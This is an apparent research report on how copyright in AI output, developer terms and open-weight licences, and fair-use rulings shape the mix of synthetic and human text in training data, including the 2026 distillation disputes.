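| United States | At most, copyright in the two changed sentences | Copyright in the 300 new words and probably the arrangement; the 500 generated words are free |
| China | Probably none in the generated text, because one short request shows little creative input | Copyright in the 300 new words; in the generated words only if records show enough creative input |
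| United Kingdom | Possibly copyright in the whole article for 50 years under section 9(3), held by the shop's owner or the AI company | Ordinary copyright in the 300 new words; possibly section 9(3) copyright in the other 500 |

To register the heavy edit in the United States, the owner would have to disclaim the generated text in the application. The light edit might not contain enough human writing to register.

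Copyright is territorial, so a trainer is generally subject to the law of the country where the copying happens. A developer can copy nearly all of the light edit onto a server in Virginia without a licence. Until Parliament repeals section 9(3), making the same copy on a server in London might require permission or an applicable exception.

In the heavy-edit case, the developer needs a licence or a legal defence for the owner's 300 words in all three countries. Although the other 500 words are free to use in the United States, this helps the developer little because its crawler copies the whole page. The developer could avoid the problem by keeping only the generated passages, but it would need the owner's drafts to identify them.

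## Does refusing copyright to AI output put more of it into training data, or less?

Copyright in AI output probably has little direct effect on which pages a crawler copies, but it may have more effect on what people publish. Someone who can't copyright an AI-made picture may charge less for it, hide how they made it, or not make it at all.

These reactions have opposing effects on the synthetic share. Free copying raises As, the fraction of synthetic material that a developer can collect. It may also raise S, the amount of synthetic material that exists, because other sites can republish an unowned article, though deduplication removes exact copies. Lower earnings reduce S and may raise H, the amount of human material, if some people go back to working without AI. Concealment lowers r, the fraction of synthetic material that a filter catches.

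Much of the public argument is about earnings. Pluralistic's *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* defends the American rule as a protection for creative workers, since a company that wants copyright has to pay people. ArtsJournal's *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (2026) warns that the same rule may keep artists from earning a secure living, because anyone can download and sell an AI-drawn character. Yang and Zhang's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024) reports that the presiding judge in one of the Chinese cases expects copyright to encourage AI use and investment. These sources differ on who benefits, but all predict that AI work will earn less without copyright.

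### What AI art sells for

Yang and Zhang cite one estimate of the loss, from Li, Cheah and Kim's *AI art in the gig economy* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2025). It found that prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US district court declared AI art uncopyrightable. The ruling was presumably the August 2023 decision in Thaler's case, which Authors Alliance's *Copyright Protection in AI-Generated Works Update* (2023) describes.

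The 32% fall in price does not show that people made less AI art. It could reflect weaker demand, which would have reduced sales too, or more freelancers offering AI art, which would have increased output.

It is also a large reaction to a ruling that only upheld an earlier Copyright Office decision. Publicity may explain some of the reaction. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), a study of 432 people, participants were most likely to assign copyright in an AI image to the person who used the model and to the artists whose work had trained it. The ruling would have been new information to buyers who believed the same.

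AI tools were also changing the market at the time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. Image generators had similar effects on design and image work. These losses are far smaller than 32%, but they are averages for everyone in the exposed occupations, not for people selling AI art.

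*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) describes a cleaner natural experiment, although it concerns a new model rather than a court ruling. An image generator that could draw only in the anime style leaked in China. The researchers collected 197,068 orders from an art platform and could compare anime commissions with other styles, which the leak did not affect. A ruling on all AI art would leave no similar unaffected group. Comparing AI art prices with human-made art prices could exaggerate the ruling's effect, because buyers who give up on AI art may buy human art instead and push its price up.

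Even if the ruling caused the whole 32% fall, the result may not apply to most web text. A company that commissions a logo wants to stop others from using it, while the kettle shop earns its money from kettles, and its limescale article brings in the same customers whether or not anyone owns the wording.

### Who uses AI and who works by hand

Yang and Zhang's model, which they revised in December 2025, shows how lower earnings could change what people make. It has a regulator, an AI company and a large number of creators, and it runs for two periods. The regulator begins by setting two levers:

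- f is the payment a creator receives for each human work that the company trains on. With f at zero, training is free, which Yang and Zhang call generous fair use.
- φ (phi) is AI-copyrightability, the income from an AI-made work as a fraction of the income from an equally good human one. At φ = 1, the law treats both alike. Yang and Zhang keep φ above zero because people can earn something from unprotected work, for example by selling it directly to a publisher.

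In each period, a creator makes one work by hand, makes one with AI, or makes nothing. Creators have different levels of skill, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only high-quality works are worth anything. Someone who works by hand produces one with probability x. With AI, the probability is a weighted average of the AI model's quality, X, and the person's skill, and the weight on the AI model is λ. The expected profits are:

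by hand: βx − cH

with AI: φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p

Here β is the creator's share of a work's value, cH and cA are the costs of making a work by hand and with AI, and p is the price of the AI tool.

Skill raises profit faster for people who work by hand than for people who use AI. As a result, the most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled create nothing. If the AI tool gets better or cheaper, people from both of the other groups start using it.

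The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas and the values Yang and Zhang use in their charts (β = 0.6, cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05, λ = 0.6 and a starting model quality of 0.4), but the paper does not report them. In this calculation, both the AI tool and the training data are free.

| φ | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | AI share of works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 6% | 49% | 11% |
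| 0.3 | 9% | 46% | 44% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Weaker protection therefore lowers the AI share of new works. Suppose φ starts at 0.6 and falls by 32%, in line with the freelancing prices. The number of AI works drops by 17% and the number of human works rises by 47%, so the AI share falls from 74% to 61%. Most of the change in the ratio of AI to human works comes from people returning to work by hand.

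For a developer who trains on everything, freer copying would have to raise As by about 76% to cancel that fall. This seems unlikely for web pages, since crawlers copy them regardless of who owns them. Concealment could offset the fall more easily. If a filter used to catch 60% of the AI works and now catches only 30%, the synthetic share returns roughly to where it started.

### When human data runs out

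In the second period, the company acquires training data and improves its model. Competition forces it to offer creators the best combination of quality and price it can without losing money. The results depend on how much unused human work already exists.

When training data is plentiful, as Yang and Zhang suppose it is for video generators, the company doesn't need new data. Free training then gives the best AI model, the highest creator income in the second period and the highest social welfare (the combined gains of creators, consumers and the company). Stronger copyright in AI output always raises creators' income, but it can hurt consumers because creators keep more of each work's value. If the initial AI model is good enough, combining free training with full copyright in AI output benefits creators and social welfare most in the long run.

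Once an AI company has used up the old data, as the paper assumes for large language models, it can learn only from human works made in the first period. If training is free, stronger copyright protection for AI output in that period makes the later model worse, because more people use AI and fewer make works the company can learn from. Paying for training data persuades some of them to work without AI again. But if the payment is too high, the company buys nothing and its model doesn't improve, so a moderate payment works best.

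Letting developers train on copyrighted work without paying helps AI development when copyright protection for AI output is weak, but holds it back when that protection is strong. Yang and Zhang suggest that if American courts treat training as fair use, it may make little sense to give AI output much protection. The United States leaves AI output unowned and mostly allows free training, which is consistent with that advice, although they also find that ruling out payment has a large drawback.

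All of this assumes that only high-quality human works can improve an AI model, so the company never trains on AI output. The analysis predicts how much synthetic and human material people make, but not how much of each ends up in the training data.

Yang and Zhang say their main conclusions hold as long as human work is more useful for training than AI work. The same formulas give a rough check. The table shows the later model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, when there is no older data and training is free:

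| φ | Only human works help | AI works help half as much as human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Full copyright protection for AI works still gives the worst model, but the damage is much smaller. The weakest protection is no longer best, because it discourages many people from making anything at all, including AI works that would have been of some use. This result still supports the warning against strong copyright for AI works, but not the case for making protection as weak as possible. How useful AI works are for training is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how developers select and mix them.

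### Why people hide AI use

The production effect also requires buyers to know which works are AI-made. Yang and Zhang assume buyers do know, citing labelling laws in China and California, penalties for fraud, and better detection tools. They leave imperfect detection to future research.

Weaker protection gives sellers more to gain by hiding their use of AI. If AI art sells for 32% less, a freelancer who can get the old price back by not disclosing AI use raises the price of each project by 47%. If everyone did this successfully, AI works would earn as much as human ones, and φ would in effect be 1. Refusing copyright would then not reduce production, but it would still make AI works harder to identify.

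Some freelancers already have commercial reasons not to disclose that they use AI. After the 2023 ruling, the platform Fiverr promised clients "authentic copyrightable services", saying they were always dealing with humans. Hwang (2025) compared freelancers on Upwork and the portfolio site Behance who mentioned AI in descriptions of their work with those who did not. Creative freelancers who labelled work as AI-made did worse, while those in other fields benefited from advertising their AI skills. The result for creative freelancers may partly reflect who chooses to label, because the freelancers who mentioned AI were smaller and less popular.

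*AI Artists on the Stand*, by Avery and Schuster, reports experiments on copyright disputes in which participants read about a company that had either hired a human designer or used an AI art system. Their legal judgments were biased against the AI-generated work.

A person can also admit to using AI but exaggerate their own part. ArtsJournal predicts that if artists need a log of their creative process to get copyright, they will "pretend they have more control than they actually do". They would be hard to catch, because the Copyright Office has no way to tell AI-generated elements from others (Brookings, *AI and the visual arts*). *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that separating the two in a song would require knowing in detail how someone made it, down to the drums and melody.

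Giving AI output full copyright would remove only the legal reason to hide AI use. Buyers who dislike AI art would still pay less for it, and newspapers rarely disclose AI use even though they don't sell articles as single copyrighted works. Hiding AI use removes the voluntary labels that filters could rely on, but detectors that analyze wording work as well as before.

### Paying the people whose work trains the models

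If refusing copyright to AI output does little to protect human work, lawmakers could pay creators for training data instead, though economists disagree about what that would do. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) reports that earlier work by Gans found a clear benefit from copyright only for small models trained on works whose owners a company can identify and bargain with. For models trained on the whole web, where such bargaining is impossible, the effect on welfare was ambiguous.

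*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) finds that such payment can lead to more AI content. The paper models a platform, such as a stock photo site, that sells two creators' works alongside the output of an AI system trained on those works. A creator who leaves the platform also withdraws her work from the training data.

Suppose a photographer pays $30 a month to stay on the platform and receives 30% of the revenue from her sales. Without payment for training data, she leaves unless her pictures bring in at least $100 a month. To keep her data, the platform has to price human-made pictures so that hers still sell. Now suppose the platform must also share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. AI sales of $200 a month are then enough to cover her costs, even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can raise the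 price of human-made pictures, and her customers switch to AI-generated ones.

Both creators are better off with payment, while consumers and sometimes the platform are worse off. The AI system has the same quality and price either way, so the payment rule alone causes the extra displacement. The effect on training data is mixed, because the photographer's pictures stay in the platform's corpus but customers take away more AI-made pictures, which a crawler may later find on the web. The argument depends on the platform needing each creator's data. A general-purpose developer with billions of pages would lose little if one photographer left.

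Payment may also change which human works people make. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) consider a single AI company that buys works from many creators and sets the prices. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds 1 to the value of the AI model, and effort h costs the creator ch²/2. The ideal effort for society is 1/c, where the cost of one more unit, ch, equals the 1 it adds. To obtain effort h, the company must pay ch for every unit, or ch² in total. Its profit, h − ch², is highest at h = 1/(2c), half the ideal.

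Creators who follow common trends fall less far short of the effort that would be best for society. Their works overlap, so extra effort from them adds little value and their ideal effort is already low. In a large market of similar creators, the company's prices bring their effort to about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the difference between these creators and original ones an originality penalty. The term means that original creators' effort falls further below the ideal, not that they receive a lower price per unit.

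Dai and colleagues argue that the problem worsens as the AI model improves, because trend-following creators rely on it more and their works become more alike. The company then has less reason to pay for new material, the price falls, and original creators may leave. If they do, even an unlimited supply of similar works cannot raise the model's quality above a fixed ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". They assume that the company pays everyone the same price because it cannot tell who is original, and they acknowledge that original creators would not leave if it could. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to their contribution, though it would need full information to do so.

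*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a payment that doesn't require anyone to detect AI. In its model, AI tools produce some types of content far more than others, so popular types become crowded while niches stay empty. A work earns more when its type is scarce relative to its audience. With one plausible setting, a work in a genre with twice as many works as its audience warrants earns 71% of the normal amount, and one in a genre with half as many earns 141%. The platform then adds a payment based on the type of work, regardless of how it was made. In the model, this leads more creators to make valuable work by hand and reduces the amount of AI content available to later models.

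The payment doesn't depend on how people work, so they gain nothing by lying about it. But the scheme relies on AI users having no control over what they get, so that each receives a random draw from the tool's usual output. A real user can ask for a picture in a neglected genre and collect the extra payment.

### Evidence for the predictions

The best-supported prediction is that AI works replace human ones. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace after it began to accept AI images. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the markets with AI images received 78% more images a month than those without, almost entirely because of AI. The number of active sellers was 88% higher, but the number of artists who did not use AI fell by an additional 23%. If human output did not grow, at least 78 of every 178 new images, or 44%, were AI-made.

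The same study found that the quality and variety of images increased, which conflicts, at least in the short run, with models that predict homogeneous content. It examined the platform's decision to accept AI images and did not test copyright.

There is also evidence that people publish less when a platform offers their work for AI training. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a photo-sharing site. Affected contributors left more often than usual and uploaded much less, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. The variety and novelty of their pictures also changed. This supports Yang and Zhang's view that the supply of human work depends on how AI companies treat it, though not their prediction that payment would restore that supply.

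On copyright, the 32% fall in prices supports only the claim that unowned AI work earns less. No one has tested whether people then make less of it or hide it more, or whether payment increases displacement. Shutterstock already shares AI revenue with its contributors, so researchers could test the effect of payment there by checking whether contributors' ordinary sales fell once the payments began. Testing the copyright rule would require counts of AI-made and human-made works before and after a change in the law, in a market where the AI tools stayed the same. Image generators were improving rapidly when the American and Chinese rulings came in 2023, so a simple comparison of output before and after them would mix the effect of the rulings with the effect of better tools.

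## What do model developers' terms and licences allow others to train on?

Copyright law leaves most AI output free to copy in the United States, but people usually get it from a company whose terms they have accepted. The large American developers give customers whatever rights exist in the output but forbid them to train a competing model on it. Licences for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly less strict.

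### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

| Terms | Who holds rights in the output | Training on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms of May 2025 | The customer | Not for AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, commercial terms of June 2025 | The customer | No access to the service to train competing AI models |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Google claims no ownership | No use of the service to develop models that compete with it |

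OpenAI's business agreement transfers to the customer the company's rights, "if any", in the output. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company terms, quotes the same words from Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms, which took effect in January 2026, transfer rights in the same way, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*. If nobody owns a chatbot's answer, the customer receives no right to stop others from copying it.

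OpenAI allows two narrow exceptions. A customer may train a model that sorts or classifies data, provided the model stays in-house, and may use OpenAI's own service to customise OpenAI's models. The kettle shop could train a program to sort its email but could not sell that program.

OpenAI's agreement restricts what customers can do with output, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* restrict the purposes for which they can access the service. A company that collected Claude's answers for customer support and later decided to train a chatbot on them could argue that it had not accessed the service for that purpose. OpenAI's restriction is missing from the list of clauses that remain in force when the agreement ends, so it is unclear whether a former customer is still bound by it.

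These terms don't specify exactly which models compete. OpenAI's agreement doesn't define "compete", and a general-purpose chatbot competes to some degree with almost any language model. In March 2023 Google avoided this problem by barring people from using its generative AI services to develop any machine-learning model, whereas its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rule out only competing ones.

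### Open-weight licences

Developers often change their licences between releases, so the table lists particular models.

| Release | Training other models on its output | Naming duty for those models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Banned, except for Llama models | None |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Allowed | Name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Allowed, but a model trained to perform like Gemma inherits Gemma's use restrictions | None |
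| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, 2024) | Allowed | Documentation must say "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | No restriction | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Allowed, explicitly including distillation | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | No restriction | None, though very large commercial products that use Kimi K2 must display its name |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | No restriction | None |
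| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, 2024) | Allowed, and promoted by Nvidia as a use | None |

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) notes that in 2024 Meta dropped its ban on training rival models with Llama's output and introduced the naming duty instead. The paper also lists open-weight licences that stayed strict. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbids using the model's images to create any other foundational generative model, and Cohere bans using Aya Expanse to generate synthetic data for commercial purposes.

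A naming duty could help outsiders trace where a model's training data came from, but only if developers follow it. DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Llama 3.3, which has the same naming rule, and called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The name includes "Llama", but not at the beginning, where the rule requires it. The duty also applies only to models, so someone who posts an article written with Llama doesn't have to mention Llama.

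### Why the terms don't travel with the text

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If the kettle shop owner got the limescale article from ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms bind that owner but not a developer whose crawler later copies the article.

Even a developer with its own OpenAI account may be free to use the article. The business agreement defines a customer's output as what the service returns in response to that customer's own input, and excludes responses to other users. Read literally, the ban covers only answers the developer requested itself, not ones it found on the web.

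Henderson and Lemley think OpenAI would usually struggle to sue the person who passed the text on, because AI companies generally let users share output. A user who worked with a competitor to get around the ban would be easier to sue. But if that user is an individual or a small business, winning would bring in little money, and the competitor would still have the data.

Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later owners of a product, for example when software displays its licence terms at every installation. An answer copied from a chatbot has no such terms attached. People also remove terms, by accident or on purpose. Henderson and Lemley describe researchers who re-upload models under different licences and data workers who submit chatbot answers as their own. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers in one summarising task had used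 a language model, so some datasets that researchers paid people to write contain model output with no terms attached.

### Can a company enforce the ban against its own customers?

To enforce its terms, a developer must first show that there was a contract. American courts usually enforce terms a user has clicked to accept, and generally refuse to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button fall in between. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not cover a company that collected public posts without logging in.

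A harder problem is pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Contract claims are state-law claims. Most courts ask whether the claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and they disagree about whether a promise is enough:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came inside a software box, even though copyright did not protect the telephone listings on the discs. A contract binds only its parties, the court reasoned, so it is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this decision.
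- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms forbade copying. The site did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim tried to control copying in the same way as copyright.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from copying and selling public posts that X did not own. Enforcing them would have let X set up a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress designed.

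Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training competitors resembles the failed claims, because an AI company, like the lyrics site, wants to control the copying of text it doesn't own. The lack of copyright in the text doesn't protect the contract from pre-emption, which also covers material that Congress deliberately left unprotected. The ban is also open to a fairness objection, since AI companies defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use, then try to deny their customers the same defence by contract.

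The argument is strongest for mass-market terms. The judge in the X case distinguished them from deals negotiated between sophisticated companies, so a large customer that signs a contract with OpenAI may be more firmly bound than someone who clicks through a sign-up page. Courts are also more willing to enforce promises to pay. Where judges follow *ProCD*, an AI company could well win. Under OpenAI's business agreement, most American disputes that reach a court go to San Francisco, where the federal appeals court has not clearly chosen between the two approaches.

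Pre-emption is also an American doctrine. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website owner could use contract terms to restrict copying of a database that had neither copyright nor database-right protection. OpenAI's European business customers contract under Irish law, so the lack of copyright in an answer would probably help them less than it would help American customers.

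Several other legal claims could support a ban on distillation, though each has limits:

| Claim | Main difficulty | When it looks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hacking law | Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a site's rules after getting in lawfully is not enough | The company had refused access and the user got in anyway |
| Ban on circumventing copyright protection | The measure has to protect a copyrighted work, and most output isn't one | Rarely |
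| Trespass to computers | In California, the owner must show harm to the machines or to its property interest in them | Mass collection slows or crashes the servers |
| Trade secrets | The law allows reverse engineering, meaning working out how a product functions by studying it | The user obtained secret material through deception |

Henderson and Lemley mostly consider users the company has authorized. AI companies' accusations in 2026 involve fraudulent accounts, which should strengthen the hacking and trade-secret claims. A court could refuse to enforce a ban on competition and still punish someone for lying to get an account.

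OpenAI might not recover much money even if it wins a claim against a customer who breaks its training ban. Its agreement lets it claim lost profits, but generally limits the total to what that customer paid over the previous 12 months. The limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which deliberate distillation might well be. OpenAI can also suspend the account or ask a court to order the customer to stop. Most other disputes go to private arbitration, which produces no public precedent.

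When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer had tried to enforce such terms in court. They suggest one reason is that AI companies themselves collect data from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could harm them more than a rival's distillation does. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Terms that would fail in court can still influence training data, because cautious developers obey them.

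### The distillation disputes

The dispute over DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 drew a political response before any legal one. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI output in violation of OpenAI's policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. It later accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to a letter described in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot.

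EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives Anthropic's figures for five of the seven Chinese labs it had accused by September. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to daily averages:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
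| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's attributions, and the figures count exchanges with Claude, not examples that a lab trained on. If each exchange attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 2.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. That is a small part of a pretraining corpus but a very large amount for the later stages of training, where developers mostly use distilled data.

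On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". Beijing had made a similar accusation against US AI firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

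The facts behind some of the claims are still disputed. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation, researchers replied that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, as with DeepSeek's R1.

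Anthropic has relied on the technical defences it described in October, which do not affect answers already on the web. It says these defences block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

At least one Chinese company, ByteDance, seems to have voluntarily avoided distilling rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

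### Whose output fills public datasets?

Early public datasets for training general-purpose chatbots contained a lot of output from OpenAI's models, though such datasets would contain little of it if developers followed the terms. Henderson and Lemley name seven well-known datasets and projects from 2023 and 2024: Alpaca, GPT4All, Orca, OpenOrca, UltraChat, UltraFeedback and WildChat. All but UltraFeedback relied mainly on answers from OpenAI's models. UltraFeedback collected answers from 17 models but used GPT-4 to grade them.

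Developers have also used these datasets to select other training data. UltraChat and WildChat supplied examples of good text for Olmo 3's quality filter, so ChatGPT's answers helped determine which web pages entered the model's training corpus.

Later datasets draw more on open-weight models. Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, used a Mistral model in 2024 to write Cosmopedia, a collection of about 30 million synthetic textbooks, stories and articles. The OpenThoughts project built its first reasoning dataset from DeepSeek-R1's answers in 2025, then switched to a Qwen model for a larger one. Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek models to generate some of the training data for its Llama-Nemotron models.

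These few prominent examples can't show each developer's share of all public synthetic data, and licences are only one possible reason for the change. Open-weight models became much better over the same period, they are cheap to run in bulk, and users could see R1's full reasoning but not that of OpenAI's reasoning models. But the terms also encourage the change. An American start-up that obeys OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms can't use their models to train a rival chatbot, but it can freely use R1 or Qwen3. American contracts may therefore be making Chinese models the usual teachers for developers everywhere who obey those contracts, and spreading any traits that pass from these teachers to their students.

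### Models that give another model's name

Some models identify themselves as a competitor's product. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a test in which DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers. Distillation could cause this mistake, but so could training on ordinary web pages, since the web contains many copied conversations in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT. DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers came in with V3's web data, which would explain the result without deliberate copying.

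In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. They compared the models' answers and concluded that the mistakes came from hallucination, meaning confident invention, rather than from copying another model. A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled from another, because a developer can train it on a few examples that contain its proper name.

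Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, combined identity tests with a measure of how closely a model's answers resemble GPT-4o's. They found signs of heavy distillation in most of the well-known models they tested, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as the exceptions. Doubao is ByteDance's model, so the result fits the reported ban. But similar answers can also come from similar web data. The legal position also depends on how a developer obtained the answers, and neither measure shows whether it bought them, downloaded them in a public dataset or crawled them from a blog.

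## How do limits on the use of human works change the mixture?

Copyright in a human work, unlike a ban in a chatbot's terms, still applies to strangers who copy the text from the web. A newspaper can sue someone who copies its articles, or sell access to them, while the kettle shop has almost no copyright in its AI-generated limescale article. Limits on human works therefore lower Ah, the fraction of human material a developer can collect, but not As, the fraction of synthetic material it can collect, so the synthetic share of the mixture rises.

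Licensed human text can also cost far more than generated text. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per book for three years of training use, split equally between author and publisher. If a book holds about 100,000 tokens, that is $50,000 per million tokens. Generating the same amount of text with a model priced at, say, $10 per million tokens costs one five-thousandth as much. Most human text on the web is still free to collect, so this difference matters only where owners can insist on payment.

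### Fair use in the American courts

To decide whether copying is fair use, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A use that serves a new purpose counts as transformative, which favours the defendant.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025, and both ruled, for different reasons, that the training in the cases before them was fair. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training Claude on books "exceedingly transformative". His summary, reproduced by Barry Sookman (2025), says Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them, but had no right to fill its library with pirated copies. *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the piracy claims were heading for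 trial. Anthropic then settled them for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. But Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. Alsup had already ruled that training on them was fair use. Under his ruling, a developer could buy a used book for perhaps $15 and scan it, which comes to about $150 per million tokens plus labour, far below the HarperCollins price.

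Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not presented adequate evidence of harm. Publishers Weekly quotes his warning that the decision does not make Meta's training lawful. He wrote in his order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that training without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances" and that companies will therefore generally need to pay.

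Chhabria was mainly concerned about market dilution, meaning that a model trained on novels could flood the market with competing novels without copying any of them. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Other critics object that copyright protects a work against copying, not competition. If more courts accept the market dilution argument, the growth of synthetic content will itself become a reason to restrict training on human works, and Ah will fall as S rises.

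The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

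*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. Both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court considered ROSS's purpose "minimally transformative, at best". The nature of the headnotes, which are largely factual, slightly favoured ROSS. ROSS had used only a tiny part of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the amount did not favour it because it could have written its questions from ten million free judicial opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The market factor also went against ROSS, which wanted to replace Westlaw.

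Mills's reading of the decision, that it rules out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, seems too broad. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) bases the holding on direct competition and a highly similar purpose, and notes that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI". A chatbot trained on novels is further from its sources than ROSS was from Westlaw, though a chatbot that answers questions about the news may be fairly close to a newspaper. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

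One such case is the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues that markets for training licences already exist and that courts should count harm to those markets. Both California judges rejected that kind of claim. The argument is somewhat circular, since owners lose licence fees only if the law requires a licence.

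The US Copyright Office takes a middle position on whether AI training is fair use. According to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office considers commercial training that produces competing content less likely to be fair use than research, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. For now, it wants licensing markets to develop without government intervention.

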